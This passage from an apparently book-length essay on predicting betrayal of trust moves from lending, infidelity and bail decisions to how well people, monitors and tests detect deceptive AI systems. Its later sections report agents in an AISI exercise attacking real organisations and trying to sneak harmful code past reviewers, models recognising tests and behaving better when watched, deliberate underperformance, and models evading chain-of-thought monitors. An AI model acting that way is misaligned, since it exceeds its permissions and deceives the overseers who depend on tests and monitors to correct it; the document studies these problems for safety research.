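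Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein's *When Words Sweat* (2019) analysed the text of more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, an American lending site. Borrowers who later defaulted were more likely to mention God, their family or financial hardship, and to plead for help. A statistical model predicted default better when it used the wording as well as the borrower's financial and demographic details.

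A borrower who writes about hardship may sincerely intend to repay and then run out of money, so the words may predict inability to pay better than dishonesty. Credit data are therefore weak evidence about betrayal, though the lender loses the same amount either way.

Lenders can profit from information that is too weak to show whether a particular applicant will repay. Suppose a lender gets back $105 on each $100 loan that is repaid and nothing on the others. If 6% of borrowers default, she loses an average of $1.30 per loan. Now suppose applicants' wording lets her divide them into two equal groups, with default rates of 4% and 8%. If she lends only to the first group, she makes an average of $0.80 per loan, although 92% of the people she turns away would have repaid her.

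### Suspicion between partners

Partners know far more about each other than a lender can learn from a photograph, and infidelity may matter more to them than any sum in a trust game. In several studies, partners separately answered questions about their own affairs and each other's. Most of these questions concern what a partner has already done, so they test whether people notice betrayal rather than whether they can foresee it.

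People in new couples often didn't notice when their partner slept with someone else. For *Do people really know their sex partners?* (2004), Drumright, Gorbach and Holmes interviewed 96 couples at clinics in San Diego. The couples had been together for less than three months. According to a summary by the Guttmacher Institute, an American reproductive health research organisation, 32% of participants said they had slept with someone else since the relationship began. Only 26% of their partners knew or suspected it. Among people whose partners reported no one else, 14% were wrongly suspicious.

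That gives an odds ratio of about 2.2, nearly the same as for strangers who talk for up to half an hour before a game. Overall, 31% of participants were wrong about their partner, and 32% would have been wrong if they had all assumed their partners were faithful. Some of these couples may never have agreed to be exclusive, in which case sleeping with someone else was not a betrayal.

Andrews, Gangestad and colleagues (2008) found greater accuracy among 203 young couples. They measured it with phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no answers. Phi was .66 for men's beliefs about their partners and .46 for women's, compared with only about .15 for the San Diego figures. Women wrongly trusted an unfaithful partner more than five times as often as they wrongly suspected a faithful one, while men made slightly more mistakes through suspicion than through trust. Some of the accurate answers may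 have come from confessions rather than skill at detecting infidelity.

Witte, El-Bassel and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of Awareness of Partner STD Risk Among Heterosexual Couples*, found that 80% of women whose partners admitted an affair believed there had been one, compared with 31% of men. But the researchers had recruited women who already knew or suspected that their partner had put them at risk, for instance by sleeping with someone else. These women also suspected 29% of the men who denied an affair, and only a third of the men they suspected admitted one.

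It is hard to tell how many of the other suspicions were mistaken, because a man who hides an affair from his partner may also hide it from an interviewer. If half of the suspected men who denied an affair were lying, two thirds of the women's suspicions would have been right. Andrews and colleagues estimated that women in their sample left out about 10% of their own affairs and that men left out none, but this estimate comes from their model, not an independent check. *Nonpaternity and Half-Siblingships as Objective Measures of Extramarital Sex* also concludes that people seem to underreport such affairs.

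Genetic tests of paternity avoid this problem, though they reveal only affairs that produce a child. *Blue Eyes Help Men Reduce the Cost of Cuckoldry* cites Anderson's survey of published estimates. Among men who were confident that a child was theirs, the median share who were wrong was below 2%, while about 30% of men with serious doubts were not the father. Men's doubts were therefore quite informative, though most of the doubters were the father.

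### Judges against a statistical model

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. A released defendant who fails to return breaks the court's trust, unless he forgot the date or had no way to get there. Unlike participants in laboratory games, judges have long experience, face serious stakes, and can see both the defendant and his file.

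In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges in New York City with a statistical model that used the defendants' files. Checking which defendants came back to court would not have been a fair comparison, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done.

Suppose 100 defendants have files that look the same, but the judge notices in court that 60 of them have supportive families. She releases those 60, and six fail to return. She jails the other 40, of whom 12 would have failed to return. A model trained only on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10% for everyone and recommend releasing all 100, when the true figure is 18%. Its estimate is too low because the judge chose whom to release using information that isn't in the files. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018)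 calls this the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so both kinds see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and 15 fail to return to court, while a strict judge releases 80 and 12 fail to return. The researchers know what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released, so they can use the model to pick ten of them to jail and count the failures among the other 80. If six of those ten had failed to return, nine failures remain, three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

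In the study's simulation, following the model could have reduced failures to appear in court, the main analysis's measure of crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are estimates, and no court had tried the policy. Judges may also have aims that the model ignores, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may serve another purpose. But Kleinberg and colleagues report that the model could reduce violent crime and racial disparities as well.

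Statistical tools have done less well in other comparisons. *Psychological AI* cites Dressel and Farid's finding that COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 variables to assess defendants' risk, predicted reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. Reoffending, however, does not necessarily involve a breach of anyone's trust.

Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially wide when people weren't told after each prediction whether it was right. Algorithms also did better when both had more information about each defendant. Judges seldom get immediate feedback and usually have long files, so the conditions that favoured algorithms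 are closer to those in court.

These results fit an older pattern. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 in which statistical formulas predicted better than people did. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, whereas a person's judgement varies with mood and with whatever is most striking about a case. Even a formula simple enough to work out by hand can be used. *Psychological AI* describes a method for producing one to predict failures to appear in court, by selecting a few predictors and rounding their weights.

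However, using a formula to predict a rare kind of betrayal doesn't change how rare it is. The table applies the same measures to a hypothetical test and two real sources of information.

| Breach and source of the forecast | How common the breach is | Betrayers suspected | Others suspected | Chance that a suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying, polygraph (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 80% | 16% | 0.5% |
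| Adviser misconduct within a year, past record | 0.6% | about 34% | about 7% | about 3% |
| Another sexual partner, suspicion in new couples | 32% | 26% | 14% | about 47% |

The suspicious partners were the worst at telling people who betrayed trust from those who didn't. Their suspicions were still right far more often than positive polygraph results would be, because sleeping with someone else was so common among these couples.

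A client has good reason to avoid an adviser with a record of misconduct even if the risk of new misconduct is only 3%, since there are plenty of other advisers. But a regulator who expelled every adviser with a record would end the careers of about 97 who would not have committed new misconduct in the following year for every three who would have. She might still expel them as punishment for past misconduct, rather than because she expected them to repeat it.

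## How well people judge AI systems

A manager who lets an AI system answer customers or approve payments makes the same kind of forecast as an employer or a lender. But many of the cues people use to judge one another are missing or mean something different. An AI system has no face, and its tone is a product of training, so a warm manner need not reflect anything like good will. Its makers, or people who use it to deal with others, may also benefit if it seems trustworthy. If these differences matter, people are likely to judge AI systems even less accurately than they judge each other.

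The lack of a face is probably the least important difference between judging an AI system and judging a person. Foo and colleagues found that faces reveal very little about honesty, and Bond and DePaulo found that people detect lies almost as well when they only hear the speaker as when they can also see them.

Tone may matter more. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) argues that cues such as typing dots and empathetic phrasing discourage users from thinking critically, and that users play an active part in deceiving themselves. An experiment in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* gives some support to this. It used Charness and Dufwenberg's die game, with a human, a humanoid robot or a plain computer box as the trustee. A promise from the robot increased trust only among people who saw the robot as very similar to a human, and a promise from the box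 had no such effect.

Unlike a person, a machine has no reluctance to break a promise unless its design or training links what it says to what it does. People who respond to a human-like machine as they would to a person may therefore trust a promise that has no bearing on what the machine will do.

Commercial motives are harder to assess. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes "dark patterns", ways of talking that steer users against their own interests, and warns that the subtler ones can look harmless and go unnoticed. Companies want their products to seem trustworthy whether or not they are honest, so this motive doesn't show which systems will cheat users. A company that would lose customers over a breach also has a reason to prevent one.

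### Betrayal or unreliability

In Baier's terms, a clock can disappoint its owner but not betray him. The same is true of AI systems if they have no intentions. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that trust in people involves beliefs about their intentions, and that AI systems have no intentions. However, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, cite studies in which a model's internal activity reflected deception while its answers looked cooperative. A sceptic can reply that a model might represent a deception without intending one.

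A forecaster needs to know whether an AI system's failures depend on being checked, and calling the system "unreliable" leaves that out. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes 1,000 payments, and a manager checks 100 at random and finds no mistakes. If mistakes are accidents, equally likely whether or not she checks, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the payments are wrong. But if the system can tell which payments she will check and diverts money only from the others, she learns nothing from her sample about the remaining 900.

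This is the problem of the patient betrayer, and it arises whether or not the system has intentions in the full human sense. We can therefore usefully call a failure a betrayal when the system's choices exploit the trustor's vulnerability, and keep "unreliable" for ordinary mistakes. The trust game fits this definition. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors* recommends the game for studying AI because the trustee's responses directly reveal how trustworthy it is.

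In most of the experiments on deceptive assistants, researchers instructed the model to deceive. Whoever writes such instructions may share the blame with the system, and a user it cheated might reasonably say that this person had betrayed her.

People seem to react differently when no person chooses the outcome. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes an experiment by Aimone and others in which trustors took the risk 63% of the time when a computer drew the outcome at random, and 49% of the time when a human trustee had chosen it. Another person received the trustee's payment in both cases, so concern for that person's earnings cannot explain the difference. The effect, which came mainly from male trustors, fits Bohnet and Zeckhauser's idea of betrayal aversion, but a random draw is a poor stand-in for an AI system that chooses between options.

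### Playing games with machines

People often trust an AI system less than a person when the system makes the decision. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games online. ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money. Participants trusted a human partner 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62%. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with humans 56% of the time and with ChatGPT 49%.

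These players expected slightly worse treatment from the machine. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated humans 2.25 and the AI 2.08 for trustworthiness and cooperativeness. People who had used ChatGPT before did not react significantly less to it. Having ChatGPT follow the other player's stated preferences, such as fairness over efficiency, did not help either.

The lower ratings may have had little basis. Dvorak and colleagues paid 647 other people to distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and the participants had difficulty unless they could also read written reasons for the choices. If the decisions looked so alike, ChatGPT was probably not a much worse partner.

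Trust did not fall when players were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, even though they expected others to hand decisions to it. If people trusted ChatGPT less only because they doubted its honesty, we would expect trust to fall here too, though by less. Dunning's account of trust as politeness may help explain why it didn't, since refusing to trust an unknown partner might insult a person, while refusing to trust a machine insults nobody.

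People may also cooperate less with a machine because they don't mind cheating it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a single game. In the trust game, both players got 30 points if the first player refused to trust the second. If the first player trusted, the second could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

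The Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, although they expected similar cooperation from both. They felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, which shows that low cooperation with a machine isn't always a sign of distrust. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either, although the researchers had predicted that people in both countries would exploit machines more readily.

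Other studies have found little or no difference between cooperation with humans and with AI. Participants in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), nearly half of the participants cooperated and expected cooperation in return, whether their partner was labeled "human" or "AI". Roughly 10% to 20% expected cooperation but defected.

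The setting may explain some of the disagreement. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that the "machine penalty" is clearest in single games without communication. It cites a 2018 study in which giving a program a set of ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to nearly the level seen between humans. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

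These experiments mostly measure how willing people are to trust a machine, not how accurately they predict its behavior. People who imagine what a person would do in the machine's place may find it hard to predict accurately. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), language models played trust games, and in the repeated version they repaid trust significantly differently from humans.

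### After a machine breaks trust

People's feelings about a breach of trust depend on whether a human or a robot committed it. In *Trust in humans and robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) programmed robots to copy the choices that humans had made in the same situations. People invested similar amounts in humans and robots but felt different social emotions about the outcome, depending partly on whether it affected another person.

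People may also withdraw trust from machines more slowly. Duncan and colleagues found that investments fell less with computer partners, but the finding is uncertain and compares whole games rather than the rounds just before and after a breach.

How much a breach should change someone's expectations depends on what caused it. In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, people repeatedly played with an algorithm that cooperated either 75% or 25% of the time. If a player knows these rates, each breach triples the odds that she is facing the less cooperative version, as it would with a human partner who cooperated at the same rates.

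Real AI systems differ from people in two ways that affect this reasoning. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, so a breach by one copy is evidence about how the others would behave in the same situation. The company can also replace the model overnight, so a customer who has used the same assistant for two years may be relying on the record of a system that no longer exists.

### Guessing where a system will succeed

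People often judge what an AI system will do next from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such judgments across 79 tasks. Participants saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. Their judgments were consistent enough for the researchers to predict, but the models did not always succeed where people expected. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

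A made-up example shows how a better model can lead a user to rely on more wrong answers. Suppose she has 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. An older model gets 99% of the easy tasks right but fails most of the hard ones, so she uses it only for the easy ones, and about 1% of the answers she relies on are wrong. A newer model does equally well on the easy tasks and gets 85% of the hard ones right. After seeing its good answers, she trusts it with all 100 tasks, and about 9% of the answers she relies on are wrong.

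Models newer than GPT-4 can do far more, but their abilities are still uneven. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It got 98% of one set of factual questions right, but only 19% of a set of very difficult academic questions. At recognising sabotage by another AI system, it was right 58% of the time. Someone who had seen only its factual answers would have expected it to do much better on the other two tasks.

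People also found it hard to tell which of the model's answers to accept. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers before giving their own. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Some would have reached the same answers alone, so these figures partly reflect how hard the questions were.

All of this concerns competence. A user who knew which sums a system gets wrong still wouldn't know whether it would give her a false answer on purpose.

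### Casual users

Candussio and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could detect deliberate deception by a chatbot. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game in which they questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers instructed one to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie when that seemed useful. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

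Players chose the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. That is better than guessing, though not by much. The players had an advantage over someone judging a single speaker, because they could compare two chatbots and knew that exactly one was deceptive. To allow for this, we can convert the percentage into the usual measure of discrimination with a formula for choices between two options:

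d′ = √2 × z(0.566) ≈ 0.24

This is almost exactly Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging whether strangers are lying. The result comes from only one experiment, but it doesn't suggest that casual users are much worse at judging a chatbot than at judging a person.

The players' methods didn't seem to help. Most asked both chatbots similar questions, which made no significant difference. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly, but a gap of this size could also be due to chance. Players who asked about details of the case did no better, perhaps because both chatbots knew the same facts. Players who asked all eight questions did no better than average.

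The two chatbots' styles differed enough to help tell them apart. The deceptive one asked the player a question about three times as often as the truthful one, and 30% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 17% of the truthful one's. A simple statistical model that used these and similar features was right 75.6% of the time. Even choosing the chatbot that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

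The comparison favours the statistical model, which the researchers fitted to hundreds of games with known answers, while a visitor might play once and learn the answer only afterwards. The model's success also depends on the particular chatbot and its instructions. A company that knew about these signs could train a chatbot to avoid them, and another chatbot might hedge to convey its uncertainty honestly.

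The players knew that somebody was trying to deceive them, which gave them another advantage over most users, such as someone asking an assistant for gardening advice.

### Reviewers reading transcripts

A reviewer can read a whole conversation afterwards and look for suspicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested how well people do this, how well an AI model does it, and whether the two do better together. They used transcripts from three collections:

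- Hidden Agenda has conversations in which an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a suspicious link, run code or find someone's email address.
- Web of Lies has conversations in which an assistant defended false answers to factual questions.
- SHADE-Arena has records of AI agents doing ordinary office tasks, such as managing accounts, while secretly carrying out a harmful one.

Between 64% and 67% of the transcripts in each collection were deceptive. The reviewers were online workers who had experience evaluating AI systems but were not experts in deception. At least three people read each transcript and answered whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The researchers put the same question to GPT-5-mini 20 times and took its most common answer.

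The researchers combined the model's and the reviewers' answers with rules that used the reviewers' answer when the model was unsure or when the reviewers were more confident. They tuned these rules on 40% of the material and tested them on the rest, which included 184 of the deception transcripts.

| Collection | Always answering "suspicious" | Single reviewer | Majority of reviewers | GPT-5-mini | Combined |
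|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 78% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73% | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 44% | 42% | 58% | 58% |

Across the three collections, the reviewers' majority verdict was right about 66% of the time, the same as calling every transcript suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right about 73% of the time, and combining its verdicts with the reviewers' did not improve on that. On Hidden Agenda, the reviewers judged one more transcript correctly than the model did.

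The rules failed partly because the model was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, which left no good way to find the transcripts on which the reviewers should overrule it. Results on the study's other tasks were similar. Across all 952 test items, the combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%. The study was far too small to confirm a difference of that size.

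Reviewers were more accurate when they saw the model's suggestions, but still less accurate than the model alone. The researchers tested this only on the 17 deception transcripts where the model was least confident. The majority of reviewers was right about 9 of these without the suggestions and 13 with them, while the model alone was right about 14.

Splitting the work into smaller questions gave the wrong answer on all 17 transcripts. The model divided each transcript into subtasks, passed the difficult ones to people and combined the answers. In one transcript, a tutor had tried to make the user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

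Xu and colleagues still think that people and models could complement each other. On SHADE-Arena, the two disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, and one of them was right each time because the question was yes or no. But two judges with no skill could disagree just as often. If the reviewers had called a random 27% of the transcripts suspicious and the model a random 73%, they would have disagreed on about 61%. The reviewers would have been right about 42% of the time and the model about 58%, which matches their actual accuracy.

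The researchers' reading of the transcripts offers better evidence. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed misconduct familiar from everyday life, such as inappropriate emails, while the model caught wrong amounts hidden in routine work. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links. The researchers found these patterns afterwards, in a small number of disagreements, so they need testing on new transcripts. If they hold, a company could send each kind of case to the better judge.

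The way the researchers classified transcripts also affects the scores. They counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive if the agent succeeded in its harmful task and as innocent if it did not. A reviewer who flagged a failed attempt as deceptive could therefore be marked wrong, which may be one reason the scores were so low. In Hidden Agenda, another AI model wrote most of each innocent conversation, so reviewers might have noticed a difference in style unrelated to honesty.

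Even a reviewer with the best of these scores would raise mostly false alarms where deception is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, a reviewer who correctly classifies 78% of deceptive conversations and 78% of honest ones would wrongly flag about 280 honest conversations for each deceptive one she caught. That ratio is worse than the polygraph's at its more sensitive setting in the National Research Council's example.

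### Experts with access to the model

An expert inside an AI company can examine things that users and ordinary reviewers don't see. She can rerun a task with one detail changed, or read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Xu and colleagues removed this reasoning from their transcripts because they found it made deception too easy to detect, both for people and for the model. They also caution that written reasoning may not be faithful to what a model is doing.

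An expert can also look for deception by measuring a model's internal activity. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases, but did no better than chance with the smallest models. Those figures measure only the method's accuracy. An expert would still have to decide how far to trust its results on a new system, when nobody knows whether that system is deceptive.

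## Testing an AI system for future breaches of trust

Developers can test an AI system in ways that people cannot test each other. They can read its reasoning, measure its internal activity, and put copies of it in the same situation hundreds of times, each with no memory of the others, to count how often a copy cheats. A lender who could do this with a borrower would expect to predict betrayal far better than anyone does from a face or a conversation.

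### Running the same situation many times

A language model's output is partly random, so two copies given the same task may behave differently. The share of copies that break the rules is a base rate for that task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published such a count in August 2026, although it had not set out to measure betrayal. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open so the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent used this access against real people and organisations, taking 19 such actions in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive the people who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real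 harm.

The agents exploited an opening that AISI had trusted them with, which looks like betrayal. But AISI can't yet say when they understood that their actions affected the real world. If an agent thought the people it deceived were characters in an exercise, its conduct was closer to a dangerous mistake than to betrayal.

The rate varied so much among the seven models that the overall figure, 8%, describes none of them well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3% of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is greater, because some agents left messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort.

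Even a precise rate would apply only to these conditions. AISI had switched off some of the safety filters normally used with these models, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. So the 21% figure is not the chance that a shop assistant built on Mythos 5 would deceive somebody. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and reports no clear sign of it outside testing.

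The result is more useful for predicting the kind of breach than its frequency. Given a hard goal, an opportunity and little supervision, at least one model will sometimes deceive strangers to finish its task. The faulty instructions don't fully explain this, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Finding no breaches in 122 runs would have been only limited evidence that the model would not breach trust later. A model that breaches trust in one of every 1,000 tasks has an 89% chance of completing 122 runs without a breach. A company that then gave it a million tasks should expect about 1,000 breaches.

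### Rehearsing ordinary use

One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use and to run far more of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described how OpenAI does this. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked these answers for 20 kinds of misconduct, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations.

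This is one of the few times anyone has scored forecasts of an AI system's conduct against what it later did. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An older set of tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. All 13 cases concern forbidden content, because the older tests covered nothing else. Across all the tracked categories, which include dishonest actions, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

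Predicting how often misconduct would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was compared with a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the categories where the rate changed, it came closer in 8 of 11, a clearer advantage.

The least accurate forecast was for a small deception in which GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated and the real software, which they say OpenAI has since addressed. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after the forecast had failed, so only later forecasts can test it.

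Agents are harder to test before release than chatbots because they change files and send requests, which is risky to let an untested model do on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and code, a model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect imitation.

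Simulating conversations is of little use for predicting rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### When the model recognises the test

The number of breaches in testing predicts breaches in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. It may not if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Like a person who waits for the right moment to betray someone, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can have a clean record that is no evidence of honesty.

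A hypothetical model deceives users in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its developers will see deception in 0.1% of test runs, while users will encounter it in 9.5% of real tasks. More test runs would make the developers more certain of the 0.1% figure but would not correct it.

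The recognition rates in this example are plausible. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model directly whether a conversation was a test, searched its reasoning for remarks about being tested for good conduct, and searched for reasoning about how others would oversee or grade it.

| Material | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions such a test | Reasoning about oversight |
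|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |

Many tests were recognizable by their format, for instance because they read like an exam. The simulated conversations did not have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them. But the first column probably overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

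A model's awareness that it is being tested can change what it does. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work with OpenAI on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to apply written rules against deception, then gave them 26 tests that differed from the training. Covert actions, such as secret sabotage, fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's runs and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's.

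After the training, the two models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested makes covert actions rarer, so the models may have improved partly because they thought they were being tested.

The models' written mentions of being tested can explain only a minority of the fall in covert actions. Even if every o3 run that mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, those runs would account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. The rest came either from a real change in conduct or from awareness of being tested that the models didn't write down, and we can't tell the two apart from these figures.

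Models' awareness of being tested can also rise without safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from a training run aimed purely at ability. The share of answers that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests for good conduct. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one such test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model voiced this awareness at a rate of roughly 9%.

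Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models a collection of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. They scored the answers with the index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, on which guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.89, distinguished tests from real use slightly better than the typical laboratory polygraph distinguishes liars from honest people.

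Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately answering badly. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's own users write. In one set of scores, 11% of the variation depended on which model had written the record, so models may partly be reacting to writing style.

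Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, and AISI could not rule this out for its agents. Developers therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehavior is always higher than the rate measured in a test.

The problem became acute with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research had early access to Astra. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

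### Reading the reasoning

When a model's conduct in a test is ambiguous, its written reasoning, which developers call its chain of thought, may show why it acted as it did. If the model writes down a plan to hide something, its developer gets a warning that a human betrayer would not give.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show in *Did you lie?* that a model's reasoning can plainly reveal that it is about to lie. They trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and to deny it. One assumed that every user was a woman. When it translated a sentence into French, its reasoning mentioned the user's sex and it chose feminine endings. When a user asked whether it knew their sex, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and then did so. A second AI system that read both the reasoning and the answers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 across the 13 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of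 the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

That figure makes the method look better than it is, as Cooney and colleagues say. They kept only examples in which the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning was bound to do well.

Even when researchers can read a model's reasoning, it can be hard to follow. Apollo Research found that models sometimes wrote pages in an odd vocabulary without reaching a clear conclusion. In one of its tests, o3 had to judge a record of itself deliberately underperforming. On rare occasions, it accepted a false claim that nobody could check its reasoning, then misjudged the record on purpose. The researchers learned of the plan because o3 had believed that claim, and a more suspicious model might have written less of its reasoning down.

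Models may also write less for the innocent reason that they can solve a problem without writing so much. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about misconduct, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as calling the decrease "substantial".

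OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that testers had told the model to try to evade them. It saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests showed fewer violations of safety restrictions overall by Astra than by its predecessor. This result is less reassuring because Apollo concluded that low rates in its own tests of Astra meant little. When a model is harder to monitor, evaluators lose one way to check whether its good conduct is genuine, though the difficulty is not itself evidence of bad conduct.

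Reasoning can show what an agent is about to do in the next few steps, in time for someone to stop it, but not what another copy will do next month with a different task.

### Measuring internal activity

A probe tries to do without the model's words. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. Researchers collect true and false statements, run them through the model and record the numbers. They then fit a formula that gives false statements higher scores than true ones. The simplest is a weighted sum:

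score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The *a*'s are the numbers recorded at one point in the model, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers then choose a cut-off, usually one that only 1% of honest examples score above.

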